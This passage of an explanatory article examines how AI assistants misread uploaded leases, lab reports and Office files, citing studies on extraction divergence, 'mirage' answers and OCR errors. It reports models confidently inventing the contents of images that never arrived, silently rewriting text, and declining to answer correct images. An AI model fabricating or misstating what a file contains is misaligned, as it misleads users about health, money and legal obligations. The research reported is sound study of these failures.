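# How AI assistants should interpret uploaded documents that may be incomplete, altered or misread

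## What an assistant can and cannot know about an uploaded document

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to make sense of uploaded leases, laboratory reports, bank statements and contracts. Suppose a tenant uploads nine pages of a twelve-page lease and asks what it would cost to move out early. The nine pages give the rent, the deposit and the length of the term, but have no clause on leaving early. An assistant that treats them as the whole lease may well conclude that the tenant owes rent until the term ends.

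Whether that is right depends on the three missing pages. In Florida, for instance, a landlord can charge a fixed early-termination fee only if the tenant accepted it by signing a separate addendum when the two made the agreement. The statute, as the Florida Senate publishes it, caps the fee at two months' rent. Addenda usually come at the back of a lease, so one could be among the missing pages. A tenant who signed it faces a capped fee, while a tenant who declined may face a claim for further rent. The first nine pages could be identical in both cases, so the assistant can't tell from them which one applies.

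The same difficulty arises with most documents people bring to an assistant. They may be incomplete, altered or misread, and the assistant usually cannot compare them with the originals.

### How many people upload documents

In March 2026, the polling firm Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 US adults for Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. About half had used an AI service in the past week, and 41% of those users, or roughly a fifth of all US adults, had at some time uploaded a file, image or document for analysis. The true share of adults is probably higher, since Ipsos asked only people who had used AI that week. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports that 39% of workers whose jobs include reading work documents use AI for that task to some extent.

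The best figures are about health. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, polled 1,343 US adults in late February and early March and found that 32% had used AI for health information in the past year. Of this group, 41%, or 13% of all adults, had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. KFF uses both "uploaded" and "entered", so the 13% may include people who typed in a few numbers without uploading a file. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reported that by June, one in five adults was using chatbots to help understand lab results.

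On January 7, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the figure had passed 300 million by July 23, when the company began offering a revised version to US users generally. Both figures count people who ask any kind of health question, and only some of them attach a file or connect a record.

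### From the issuer to the model

A document passes through several people and programs before a model receives it. It starts with an issuer, the person or organization that produced it, such as a landlord, a laboratory or a bank. Even the issuer can make mistakes, such as when a laboratory prints one patient's result under another's name or a landlord types the wrong end date on a lease.

The document then goes to a holder, who may be the user or someone who later forwards it, such as a relative, letting agent or employer. Holders lose pages, keep the draft and throw away the signed version, and occasionally change the text. More can be lost when the holder scans or photographs the paper. A scanner may pull two sheets through at once, or a phone photograph may cut off the column of normal ranges on the right of a laboratory report.

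The next step, extraction, is the one users see least. Other software turns the file into text, images or both, and the language model works from the result. How much of the file reaches the model depends on the file type. OpenAI's *File inputs*, a guide for developers, describes sending both the text and page images of a PDF to models that can process images. The same system takes only the text from a Word file or slide deck, and it handles spreadsheets through a separate process. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also pairs each PDF page's text with an image of the page.

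What the model receives can also depend on a document's length and where the user uploads it. Claude's chat product processes text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages, according to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*. Suppose the tenant's lease is part of a 130-page packet of moving papers, and the tenant accepted the early-termination fee by ticking a box by hand. The model may receive the words of the clause without the tick that shows the tenant accepted it. ChatGPT can analyze images in a PDF attached directly to a chat, but it may not receive the embedded images if the user saves the same PDF as a project file, according to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*.

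Even a plain number can differ between what the user sees and what the assistant receives. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, describes a budget spreadsheet whose total is stored as 1,000,000 but formatted to display in thousands. A person who opens the file in Excel sees $1,000, while widely used extraction software passes on 1,000,000. Li calls this kind of mismatch "extraction divergence".

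The model then has to interpret what it received, often without enough context. A blood test result means little without its unit, and the rules on ending a lease vary with the place and the date. Even a reference to "page 9" can be ambiguous, because the page numbers printed on a document may differ from those in a PDF viewer, so Anthropic advises users to cite the viewer's numbers.

Errors at different steps can look identical to the assistant. A tenant might upload nine pages because the letting agent sent only nine, the scanner skipped three, or the tenant picked the wrong file. Each error needs a different fix, and the tenant can usually work out which one occurred more easily than the assistant can.

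### Five properties of a document

"Is this document reliable?" combines several questions, and the answer to one doesn't settle the others. The table lists five properties and gives, for each, a case in which the property holds but something else has gone wrong.

| Property | Meaning | Holds, yet the document misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Where the document came from and whose hands it passed through | The tenant downloaded the lease from the landlord's own website, so its route is clear, but the site still carries last year's lease |
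| Authenticity | The document really comes from the issuer it names | The bank did issue the statement, and someone later changed the balance |
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the document since its issue | A swindler writes a reference from an invented employer, and nobody touches it afterwards |
| Completeness | Nothing that bears on the question is absent from the document or the set of documents | All twelve pages of the lease are present, with a false rent figure on page two |
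| Currency | The document was still in force, or its result still applied, on the date in question | The tenant's nine pages come from the lease now in force |

An uploaded document can come from a known source and be genuine, unaltered and complete, but still be too old to answer the user's question. For example, a patient might download a full kidney function test from the hospital's website, upload it unchanged, and ask whether a drug is safe to take today. If the test is three years old, relying on it can lead to a bad answer.

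Unlike the other four, provenance is a history, and a person may know all, part or none of it. A forwarded photograph with no known history can still be genuine, whole and up to date, so not knowing its history only removes one reason for confidence in it.

Completeness and currency also depend on what the user asks. The tenant's nine pages may be enough to find the monthly rent but not the cost of leaving. An expired lease is the right document for a dispute about last year's deposit. An assistant therefore cannot settle whether a file is complete or current when it arrives, because a follow-up question can make an adequate document inadequate. None of the five guarantees that the contents are true, since an issuer can be mistaken or dishonest.

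### What the assistant lacks, and what tools add

A lawyer with the tenant's nine pages would ask for the signed original, phone the letting agent and read the rest of the correspondence. A chat assistant that has only the upload cannot compare it with the original or contact the issuer, and it does not know what other documents the tenant has.

The assistant also doesn't know why the user is asking. The tenant may be planning a move, preparing for a dispute or checking a draft before signing it, and the nine pages look the same in each case. The assistant depends on the user's account, which can skew the answer. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health on invented patients soon after its launch. The tool was more likely to suggest less urgent care when users played down their symptoms or mentioned friends or relatives who did, according to TechTarget's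 *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*.

Tools can fill some of these gaps. An assistant with web search can look up the Florida statute, learn that a separate addendum matters, and so have reason to ask for one. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can read an uploaded file's metadata, such as its author or creation date. If the tenant grants access to an email account, the assistant might find the missing pages there. But web search cannot recover a private lease, and a creation date may only be the date someone scanned the paper.

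Connected record systems leave fewer steps between the original record and the assistant. In January OpenAI arranged access to US health care providers through b.well, a health data network company. The revised July version accepts Apple Health, records from supported US hospital systems, and the health services One Medical and Function Health. Microsoft and Amazon have also released health chatbots, and such tools typically let users connect their records, according to Healthcare Dive. Anthropic offers similar features to some Claude users, according to PBS's *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot*.

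A record that comes straight from the hospital's system has not been scanned or photographed by the user. Its source is clearer than that of an uploaded file, and the user has less opportunity to alter it before it reaches the assistant. The improvement in completeness and currency is much smaller. OpenAI warns that connected information may be incomplete or out of date, such as when a medication stays on the list after the patient has stopped taking it, and advises users to check important details against the original source. Users can also remove conditions and medications they consider no longer relevant and add missing details. These changes may well make the list more accurate, but they also mean that the assistant can be working from a hospital record that the patient has edited.

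A connected record may also go unused in a conversation. In the January version, ordinary chats could not access Health files, yet more than 70% of early users' health-related conversations took place outside the Health section, and so without the connected records. In the July version, ChatGPT can use connected records in any chat, but by default it asks permission first, and the user can refuse.

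### Innocent faults and unwitting victims

Most faults in uploaded documents probably have ordinary causes. People photograph only the signature page, or download the first attachment and miss the second. They also tend to ask before the paperwork is finished. In the KFF poll, 28% of those who used AI for health said a major reason was that they received test results before they could discuss them with a provider. Someone in that position may have only one of several reports and not know that others are coming.

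Users also leave things out because they do not know what matters. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (American Academy of Family Physicians, 2026) discusses research in which participants often gave too little information for a diagnosis, and concludes that health chatbots must get better at asking for details that patients may not realize are relevant. The tenant is in the same position, since few people would guess that the cost of leaving depends on a separately signed sheet.

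Some people alter documents or choose which genuine ones to show, but the person who uploads an altered file may not be the one who altered it. In the attack that Li studies, someone builds a misleading Office file and emails it or posts it online as a template. The victim opens it, notices nothing odd and gives it to an assistant. Similarly, a tenant could unknowingly upload a lease that a dishonest agent had doctored. An assistant that treats every discrepancy as evidence against the user will insult many honest people and fail victims when they most need to hear that something is wrong with the file.

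### Two ways to be wrong

An assistant can err by trusting a faulty document or by casting doubt on a sound one, so measuring its skepticism requires two rates. The catch rate is the share of faulty documents that it flags for the right reason. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound documents that it flags as faulty.

Suppose 100 tenants upload leases, and 20 are missing a page relevant to the tenant's question. The assistant points out the gap in 15 of those 20, a catch rate of 75%. It also raises a groundless doubt about 8 of the other 80, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Questioning the signature on a lease whose only fault is a missing addendum would not count as a catch, because the tenant would check the wrong thing.

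An assistant can easily catch more defective documents or raise fewer false alarms if it ignores the other goal. If it adds "this document may be incomplete" to every answer, it flags all 20 defective leases but also all 80 sound ones, and its users soon learn to skip the warning. An assistant that never questions a document raises no false alarms but misses all 20 defective leases.

An assistant can also be too cautious in some cases and not cautious enough in others. This happened in the Mount Sinai test, which assessed judgments of medical urgency, not the handling of faulty documents. Across 960 mock scenarios, TechTarget reports, ChatGPT Health underrated 48% of the emergencies and also failed on 35% of the non-urgent cases. Making the tool more cautious overall might have caught more of the emergencies, but it would not have helped patients it was already sending to a doctor unnecessarily.

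## Confirming that the document arrived and is the right one

A file may never reach an assistant because the user forgot to attach it, the upload stalled, or an app dropped it before passing the message on. A file that does arrive may be cut short, or it may be last year's lease when the question is about this year's. Before interpreting a file, an assistant needs to confirm that the file arrived, is complete, and is the one the user means.

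A lawyer who opens an empty envelope doesn't go on to describe the lease. AI models sometimes do the equivalent.

### Answers about images that never arrived

For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University wrote Phantom-0, a test of 200 questions about images, and sent the questions to models with no image attached. The test has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, handwriting and license plates. A typical question asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". The researchers used GPT-5 to classify the answers, counting an answer as a "mirage" if it described the nonexistent image without any sign of doubt.

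They tested models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. The answers were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas license plate, BYR 3342, and transcribed a handwritten reminder to check the expiration date on the milk. GPT-5 wrote a standard radiology report describing a normal chest X-ray.

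For most models, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% when the researchers also told them to base their statements on the visual evidence. Evaluations often include such instructions, which are meant to keep models' answers faithful to the image, but here the instruction probably worked as a hint that an image existed.

The main tests used the companies' developer interfaces for building apps. The models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' chat products, which suggests that those products have extra safeguards. But adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" brought mirages back to similar rates. An app that adds such a line when the user selects a file, and then loses the file, would create the same conditions.

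Asadi and colleagues tested medical mirages by asking Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each, in a prompt that claimed one image was attached. The model sometimes answered "normal", noted that the image was missing or declined to diagnose, but diseases were more common overall. The frequent ones included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A user whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis based on no image. A false "normal", like the one GPT-5 gave for the chest X-ray, could do more harm if it persuaded someone not to see a doctor.

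Phantom-0 tests images, so it applies most directly to photographed or scanned documents. It doesn't show how often a model invents the contents of a missing Word file.

### Correct answers without the image

Even a correct answer is poor evidence that the file arrived. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six standard image and video tests but withheld the images. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average.

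To check whether the models were simply guessing from the wording, the researchers ran GPT-5.1 on three of the tests in two ways. In one version they removed the images without comment, and in the other they told the model that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three tests when the model was told to guess, which suggests that it was not simply guessing in the first version.

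Asadi and colleagues suggest that the two prompts put the model into different modes. When told the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from the question. Otherwise it acts as if the image exists and describes one that fits, and in doing so it picks up subtle patterns in how the test's questions and answers go together. They infer this from scores and did not examine the model's internal workings. Whether or not they are right, the lower score is no reason to avoid telling a model that a file is missing, because patterns in published tests are unlikely to help with one patient's potassium level.

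In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of two models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, with the images present. They labeled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave nearly the same answer without the image, and found that they could distinguish such answers from others by the models' internal activity. They propose two kinds of mirage. In the first, the model answers from habits of language alone. In the second, it forms a false internal picture and answers from that. Removing giveaway wording from questions would help only with the first kind. This distinction is still a hypothesis, but the experiment raises the possibility that a file can arrive and have little effect on the answer.

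Software can check whether a model is using a file by asking the same question with and without it. If the answer doesn't change, the model may not be using the file, although some answers are easy to predict anyway. Asadi and colleagues report that, in a companion study on heart images, a system built around such comparisons cut mirages to zero without losing diagnostic accuracy.

### Why ordinary training permits mirages

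Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train models on images. Each training example has an image, a question and a correct answer, and the model incurs a penalty that grows as the probability it gave to the correct answer shrinks. Imagine one model that reads the image and another that ignores it and predicts the answer from the question alone. If each does its job as well as possible, the difference between their average penalties is:

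L(ignores image) − L(reads image) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Here A is the answer, Q the question and V the image. H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty given both the question and the image. The difference, I(A; V | Q), is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer when the question is already known. When this reduction is small, training barely penalizes a model for ignoring the image.

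Suppose people send photographs of potassium results and ask whether the level is normal, and the correct answer is yes 95% of the time. A model that ignores every photograph and assigns "yes" a 95% probability receives an average penalty of about 0.29 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If normal and abnormal results were equally common, the average penalty for ignoring the photographs would be one bit.

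This can't explain every mirage. Nobody can predict a license plate from the question, so training heavily penalizes a model that ignores pictures of plates, yet Gemini 3 Pro still invented one. Ahmed and colleagues' second argument covers such cases. Standard training always pairs a question with its proper image, so the model never learns what to do when the image is missing or wrong. They suggest that it responds as if it had seen the most likely image for that question. Because people tend to save medical images that show something noteworthy, the most likely image often shows disease, which would account for the alarming diagnoses.

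### Training on missing and wrong images

Their remedy, TIDE, adds the missing cases to training. In the first stage, the model learns to distinguish the correct image for a question from incorrect ones. In the second, it is given each question separately with the correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and an image of a different kind. It learns to answer when the image is correct and to decline otherwise.

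Ahmed and colleagues applied TIDE to ten openly available models, training some more than once, for a total of 15 trained versions. They tested these on 1,000 new questions about material that included documents, X-rays and video frames. Before TIDE, the models gave mirage answers to between 45.0% and 88.2% of the blank and wrong images. Afterward, the range was 2.9% to 18.1%. The automatic grader counted too many answers as mirages when checked against human judgments, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

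The averages for four training runs of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, show where the errors remained:

| What the model received | Error | Before TIDE | After TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image of a different kind | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | Declined to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

For uploaded documents, the most important case is probably a wrong image of the same kind as the right one. Many people could upload an expired lease or a spouse's blood test by mistake, but few would upload a vacation photo in place of a lease. TIDE nearly eliminated mirages on blank images but cut them by only about a third on wrong images of the same kind.

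It also made the model decline to answer more often when it had the correct image, an error called false abstention. The false abstention rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs and was highest in the runs with the fewest mirages. In one run of another model, InternVL3-8B, the rate was 44.3%.

The results support the argument about missing training examples more strongly than the one about small penalties. The first stage alone, which rewards the model for telling images apart, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. In a separate comparison on the same model, training it to decline unanswerable questions about correct images left the rate at 77.3%, while training it with blank and wrong images lowered the rate to 6.1%. A model apparently needs training on missing and wrong images to learn to detect them.

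Larger models did better even without TIDE, but size didn't solve the problem. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the mirage rate fell from 45.0% with 7 billion parameters to 28.1% with 72 billion.

### Missing-file tests in system cards

The Phantom-0 results cover models from 2025. System cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish with new releases, contain evidence about some later models.

Since it launched GPT-5, OpenAI has used a test that removes the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and measures how often the model tries to answer anyway. The test appeared on a slide in the launch video, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*.

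Newer models have not always done better. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), when prompts set strict output rules, GPT-5.1 Thinking tried to answer 34.3% of questions about missing images and GPT-5.2 Thinking tried to answer 88.8%. Some of these prompts demanded only an integer, and OpenAI found that the newer model prioritized following the format over declining to answer. With looser rules, the figures were 34.1% and 54%, so the format explains much of the increase but not all of it. In the same card, the rate of deceptive answers in real ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so a model can become more honest in everyday use while getting worse at noticing a missing image.

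Ahmed and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Telling the model to answer directly raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%, but only from 13.9% to 15.6% after TIDE. An app that asks a model to return only the balance on a bank statement should therefore also let it return "no file received".

Models can also fail to ask for missing information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that, on health questions, GPT-5.4 sought context much less often than GPT-5.2 and was worse at seeking it when information might be missing.

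In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a test of 500 prompts that lack something the model needs. The user may mention an attachment that isn't there, leave a blank in a template or refer to a conversation that never happened. The model should point out the gap and ask for the missing material. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.8%, according to *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026).

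Those figures are easy to misread because a chart in the Mythos Preview card appears to present such scores as hallucination rates, which would make the best model look like the worst. *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest*, a LessWrong forum post, points out the contradiction and suggests a labeling mistake. Anthropic's text supports that explanation, since it gives Mythos Preview the lowest hallucination rate. The two models therefore failed on about 6% and 8% of the prompts. Everyday failure rates may well be lower, because Anthropic selected prompts on which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, tended to fail.

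Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 invented or misrepresented files, tool outputs and earlier messages significantly less than previous Claude models. The result comes from simulated conversations that another model scored for both severity and frequency. It helps compare Claude models but doesn't measure how likely one is to overlook a failed upload.

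### Files that arrive only in part

A partly delivered file can be harder to notice than a missing one, because the assistant still answers from real text. Software may cut off a long file at a size limit. It may also split the file into passages and give the model only those that seem to match the question, a method called retrieval. In the tenant's 130-page packet, retrieval might find the clause on giving notice but miss an addendum that calls the early-termination fee "liquidated damages". The assistant could then quote the lease accurately and still misstate the cost of leaving.

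Little public evidence shows how often this happens without a warning. In *Assistant doesn't seem to read whole file attachment*, a thread on the feedback forum of the search company Kagi, one user describes asking Claude to pull information from a Word document. On its own website, Claude found two categories of notice that it missed when used through Kagi's Assistant. When the user pointed out the error, the Assistant tried again and still got it wrong.

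The user suspected that Kagi had passed on only part of the file, but also thought that its hidden instructions to the model or the way it converted the document might be the cause. One complaint isn't enough to establish which it was, and a model can answer differently each time it is given the same file. Still, the user had a second answer to compare with the first, which most people wouldn't have.

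The model often can't detect by itself that part of a document is missing. If it receives 40 pages that end at a natural break, there may be no sign that the software dropped another 90. The software can count the pages in the original file and report to the model how many of them it passed on.

### The receipt check

An assistant can expose many of these failures by stating what it received before it explains what the document means. It should give the file name, the page count, the document's date and the person it names. It might tell the tenant, "I received lease-signed.pdf, which has nine pages, is dated June 1, 2025, and names Maria Lopez as the tenant."

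The tenant can quickly see whether the lease is the right one. An unexpected file name suggests the wrong attachment, and an old date may mean an expired version. A roommate's name on the lease would show that it is the roommate's. A low page count could mean that the software cut the file short or that the tenant's own copy was already missing pages.

The details that the assistant uses to confirm an upload have to come from the file, because a model can invent details such as a tenant's name. The upload software should supply the file name and page count, but only after confirming that the contents reached the model. The model should read the date and name from the document. If Maria Lopez has already typed her name into the chat, repeating it is little evidence that the model read the file, so the assistant should add something she hasn't mentioned, such as the landlord's name.

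If the assistant states the name and date of the document it received, the user can decide whether it is the right one. Ahmed and colleagues instead had Qwen2.5-VL-7B decide whether an image supported the question before answering. Mirages fell to 0.8%, but the model declined to answer 71.4% of the time when the image was correct. Stating the details adds only a sentence for the user to read. If they fit the question, the assistant can continue in the same reply. If the name or date conflicts with what the user asked, it should check with the user first, and if no file arrived, it should ask for the upload again.

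## Checking that the model reads what a person sees

Even after the tenant confirms that the right nine-page lease arrived, the assistant can't assume that the rent it received is the rent printed on page two. Extraction may have dropped or changed something, or the model may have misread a blurred digit. The assistant can then reason correctly from a wrong number, and the answer will look normal to anyone who doesn't check the page.

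### Text extraction and page images

In text extraction, software copies the characters stored in the file. With page images, software makes a picture of each page as it would look on screen, and a vision model (a language model that also accepts images) reads the picture. A scan or photograph has no stored characters to copy unless someone has run it through optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of letters into text.

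Text extraction reproduces stored characters exactly but can lose the information a human reader gets from formatting and layout. A page image keeps the layout, but the model has to recognize every character, so it may miss a faint decimal point.

Text extraction is the usual choice for Office files, and Li puts its cost at roughly a hundredth of that of reading page images. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that transcribing documents cost an average of 6.5 cents a page with Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.7 cents with Gemini 4 Argon on a low-effort setting. At the higher price, reading the tenant's 130-page packet of moving papers once would cost about $8.45.

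Paying for page images doesn't always improve accuracy. In *SynthDocBench*, Verma, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the same long reports as extracted text and as page images. On questions that combine several facts, it answered 80% correctly from text and 36% from images. On chart questions the order reversed, with 30% correct from text and 46% from images, because much of a chart's information is in shapes and positions. GPT-4o is an old model, and the text results leave out 263 of the 1,788 questions because of processing failures, so the reversal is more informative than the exact figures.

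### How extraction changes an Office file

Li ran seven spreadsheet extractors on a cell that stores 1,000,000 but displays $1,000, like the one in the budget spreadsheet. Six returned the stored number, and only Apache Tika/POI returned the displayed one.

This can cause trouble even when nobody intends harm. Accountants often show figures in thousands. A person who sees 1,000 under the heading "$ thousands" reads it as one million dollars. A model that receives the underlying value, 1,000,000, under the same heading could report one billion dollars.

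Li traces such differences to three decisions that every extractor makes. The first is selection, or which parts of the file to read. Some extractors read only the main body of a Word file. A pump manual might state the maximum safe pressure, 80 psi, in its page footer, and the model would then never receive that limit.

Interpretation determines whether to apply display rules, and the budget error occurs at this stage. Serialization turns a two-dimensional layout into a single sequence of words. Suppose three text boxes on a slide read, from left to right, "Contractor indemnifies Client", meaning that the contractor covers the client's losses. PowerPoint files don't define a reading order for text boxes, so an extractor may produce "Client indemnifies Contractor", which keeps every word but reverses the obligation.

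To measure how common these differences are, Li put unique marker words in the many places an Office file can hold text, which the study calls channels, and ran ten widely used extractors on the files. In 31 channels, at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees. The extractors included hidden content in 19 of these channels and left out visible content in the other 12. PowerPoint extractors mostly included hidden content, while Word extractors mostly left out visible content.

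The features involved are common in ordinary files. Li checked 2,229 real ones from a research collection and national open-data portals:

| File type | Feature | Share of files | Possible effect on the model's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Format that changes the displayed value | 7% | A different number from the one on screen |
| Spreadsheet | Hidden sheet | 6% | Figures that the user has never seen |
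| Word document | Footer | 56% | Missing text |
| Word document | Footnote | 13% | Missing exceptions or definitions |
| Word document | Hidden text | 7% | Sentences that don't appear on the page |
| Presentation | Speaker notes | 71% | Remarks that the slides don't show |

These figures measure opportunities for error. Most footers probably contain little more than a page number, and speaker notes can help a model understand a slide. But the footer of a lease may contain the version date, which the assistant would need to distinguish the current form from last year's.

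### Trials on deployed assistants

In October 2026, Li tested whether such differences mislead real products. Li used five scenarios, each with a file that looked normal to a person but read differently when software extracted its text. None of the files contained hidden instructions to the model, which are a separate problem. Li tried each scenario ten times on four chat assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot) and four coding agents, which can open and inspect files with their own tools.

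In 64% of the 400 trials, the systems adopted the wrong reading of the file and mentioned no discrepancy. The number format was the most effective, misleading all four chat assistants every time and three of the four coding agents in at least nine trials out of ten.

Products from the same company differed greatly. The files misled the Claude chat assistant in 80% of trials but the coding agent Claude Code in 24%. They misled Google's Gemini in 100% of trials but its coding agent, Antigravity, in 22%. The two agents that did well often unpacked the file and looked at its parts, while the other two relied on standard extraction.

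Another experiment supports the view that extraction caused the errors. Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 only the extracted text from four of the scenarios. All three answered incorrectly in every trial, but correctly in every trial when the text matched what a person would see. A stronger model may therefore not help if it receives the same wrong text.

The trials used only a few files, all built to mislead, so the 64% figure is a poor guide to how often an ordinary spreadsheet would fool an assistant. The trials do show that deployed products often don't check for differences between what the model reads and what a person sees.

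Li proposes a check called Prism. It applies the file format's rules to work out which text Office would show and how it would display each number. This takes about half a millisecond per document. Where the format doesn't determine the layout, as with text boxes on a slide, Prism draws the page with two different programs and has a vision model read both versions. If the two readings differ, it flags the passage as ambiguous. This step takes about 12 seconds, and nearly all presentations need it.

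On 28 new test files, ordinary extraction misled the three models in all 84 answers, and Prism's text misled them in none. When used to check other extractors, Prism flagged 5 of 193 ordinary files, or 2.6%. Li made the 28 files from the same kinds of divergence that Prism addresses, so the test partly measures whether Prism works as designed. Prism also doesn't yet recover the text of charts in spreadsheets. One of its two drawing programs misreads the budget's number format, so a rendered page doesn't always match what Excel displays.

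### Misread characters in scans and photographs

When the file is a picture, the errors are in individual marks rather than formatting. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of a model reading a medical measurement of 114 × 55 mm as "11455mm". In *OCR or Not?* (2026), a model misread the part number KL-840I as KL-8401, mistaking the capital I for a 1. *MedRepBench* (2025), a test built on medical reports, found three recurring problems: wrong characters in small-print values and units, values attached to the wrong part of a table, and missed flags for abnormal results.

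Such errors can occur even on a clean page. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) describes a system that read a clean table of environmental, social and governance scores. It kept all three scores but dropped the label "Social" and the 25% weight beside it, leaving one score without a name.

*A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.4-mini could extract scores from handwritten clinical forms. The model got 88% of the scores right on scanned tests of memory and thinking, and about 97% on questionnaires about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

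The researchers then reviewed every error. On the memory tests, 35% of the 260 errors were misread numbers, and 14% were numbers that were not on the page. Another 31% came from ambiguous clock drawings, where the model's reading was often reasonable. On the questionnaires, poor scans caused 24% of the 497 errors, invented marks caused 17%, and reading the wrong row caused 5%. A better scanner would therefore have prevented only some of the errors.

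Handwritten prescriptions are harder still for small models that run on a phone. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) tested two of them on the OCR text of photographed prescriptions. One recovered 1 of 45 medications, and the other recovered 3. The second model came close to the right name for 11, but it often copied the OCR software's misspellings, and a safety filter that required an exact match rejected 7 of those 11. The filter still let through six outputs that the study classed as unsafe, because it accepted text that the model had taken from signatures and lines of advice. The models behind the main chat assistants are far larger, so these rates don't apply to them, but an app that works offline may well use a model of this size.

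Standard accuracy scores can hide such mistakes. If a transcript of a 3,000-character page has one wrong digit, it is 99.97% accurate, even if the error changes a rent of $1,250 to $1,350. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) raises the same objection to tests on prescriptions, which penalize a misread letterhead as much as a misread dose.

Doulcet and colleagues designed their scores to drop sharply for errors that could mislead a reader. In one of their examples, a Mistral OCR system invented an entire table of percentages. Under an older measure, that output scored 98.6 out of 100, the same as a competing output without the invented table. Under the new measure, they scored 58.7 and 100. The competing output came from LlamaIndex, which employs the researchers and whose product ranks first overall. The company also decided how serious each kind of error is, so the ranking deserves some caution. Its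 catalog of errors is still useful, and includes a misplaced decimal point, a missing unit, a lost minus sign, and a label that splits in two and pushes every value in the row one column to the right.

### Text that models correct or invent

A vision model may also replace the text on the page with more likely text. For example, it will often transcribe the misprint "prbolem" as "problem". *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tested this by altering about 5% of the characters on 1,455 otherwise clean pages in English, Chinese and Korean, then asking 15 systems to transcribe the pages.

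When traditional OCR programs misread a scrambled English word, they never restored its original spelling. Restored spellings made up 24% of such errors for GPT-5.4-mini and 59% for olmOCR, a vision model specialized for documents, but none for Gemini 3 Flash. The paper sometimes describes these figures as shares of all scrambled words, but that can't be right, because GPT-5.4-mini misread only about 3% of those words. Silent correction was therefore uncommon, but hard to notice because the result was a normal word.

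Altering a few words also raised the error rate on the words around them. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the rate rose from 0.4% on clean pages to 2.9% on the unaltered words of pages with scrambled words. Telling two of the models not to correct anything cut the added errors by roughly 30–50% but slightly increased errors on clean pages.

Lee and colleagues did not alter numbers, so their results don't show how often a model "corrects" a dose or a price. Names are an obvious risk, though. A model could change a landlord's name from "Smyth" to the more common "Smith", and the tenant would address a formal notice to the wrong person.

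Poor images make a model more likely to invent text. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compared traditional OCR programs with vision models on 175 pages of microfilm from Uruguay's military dictatorship. The vision models generally made fewer errors. On the typical page, the best of them, Qwen 3.6, got 1.7% of characters wrong, against 5.7% for the best traditional program. But Qwen's average error rate across all pages was 11.2%, because it occasionally failed badly.

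The vision models skipped passages, fixed spelling mistakes, added text and replaced words with others that fit the sentence. The researchers had told the models that accepted free-form instructions not to correct the text or invent missing parts, but Qwen still corrected some misspellings and left others alone. When a traditional program can't read a word, it tends to produce visible nonsense, whereas a vision model may produce a fluent sentence with the wrong name in it.

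When text is blurred or covered, an assistant should mark the part it can't read. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) introduced a test that uses identity cards, invoices and prescriptions to measure whether models separate the characters they can read from those they would have to guess.

### Errors in the middle of long documents

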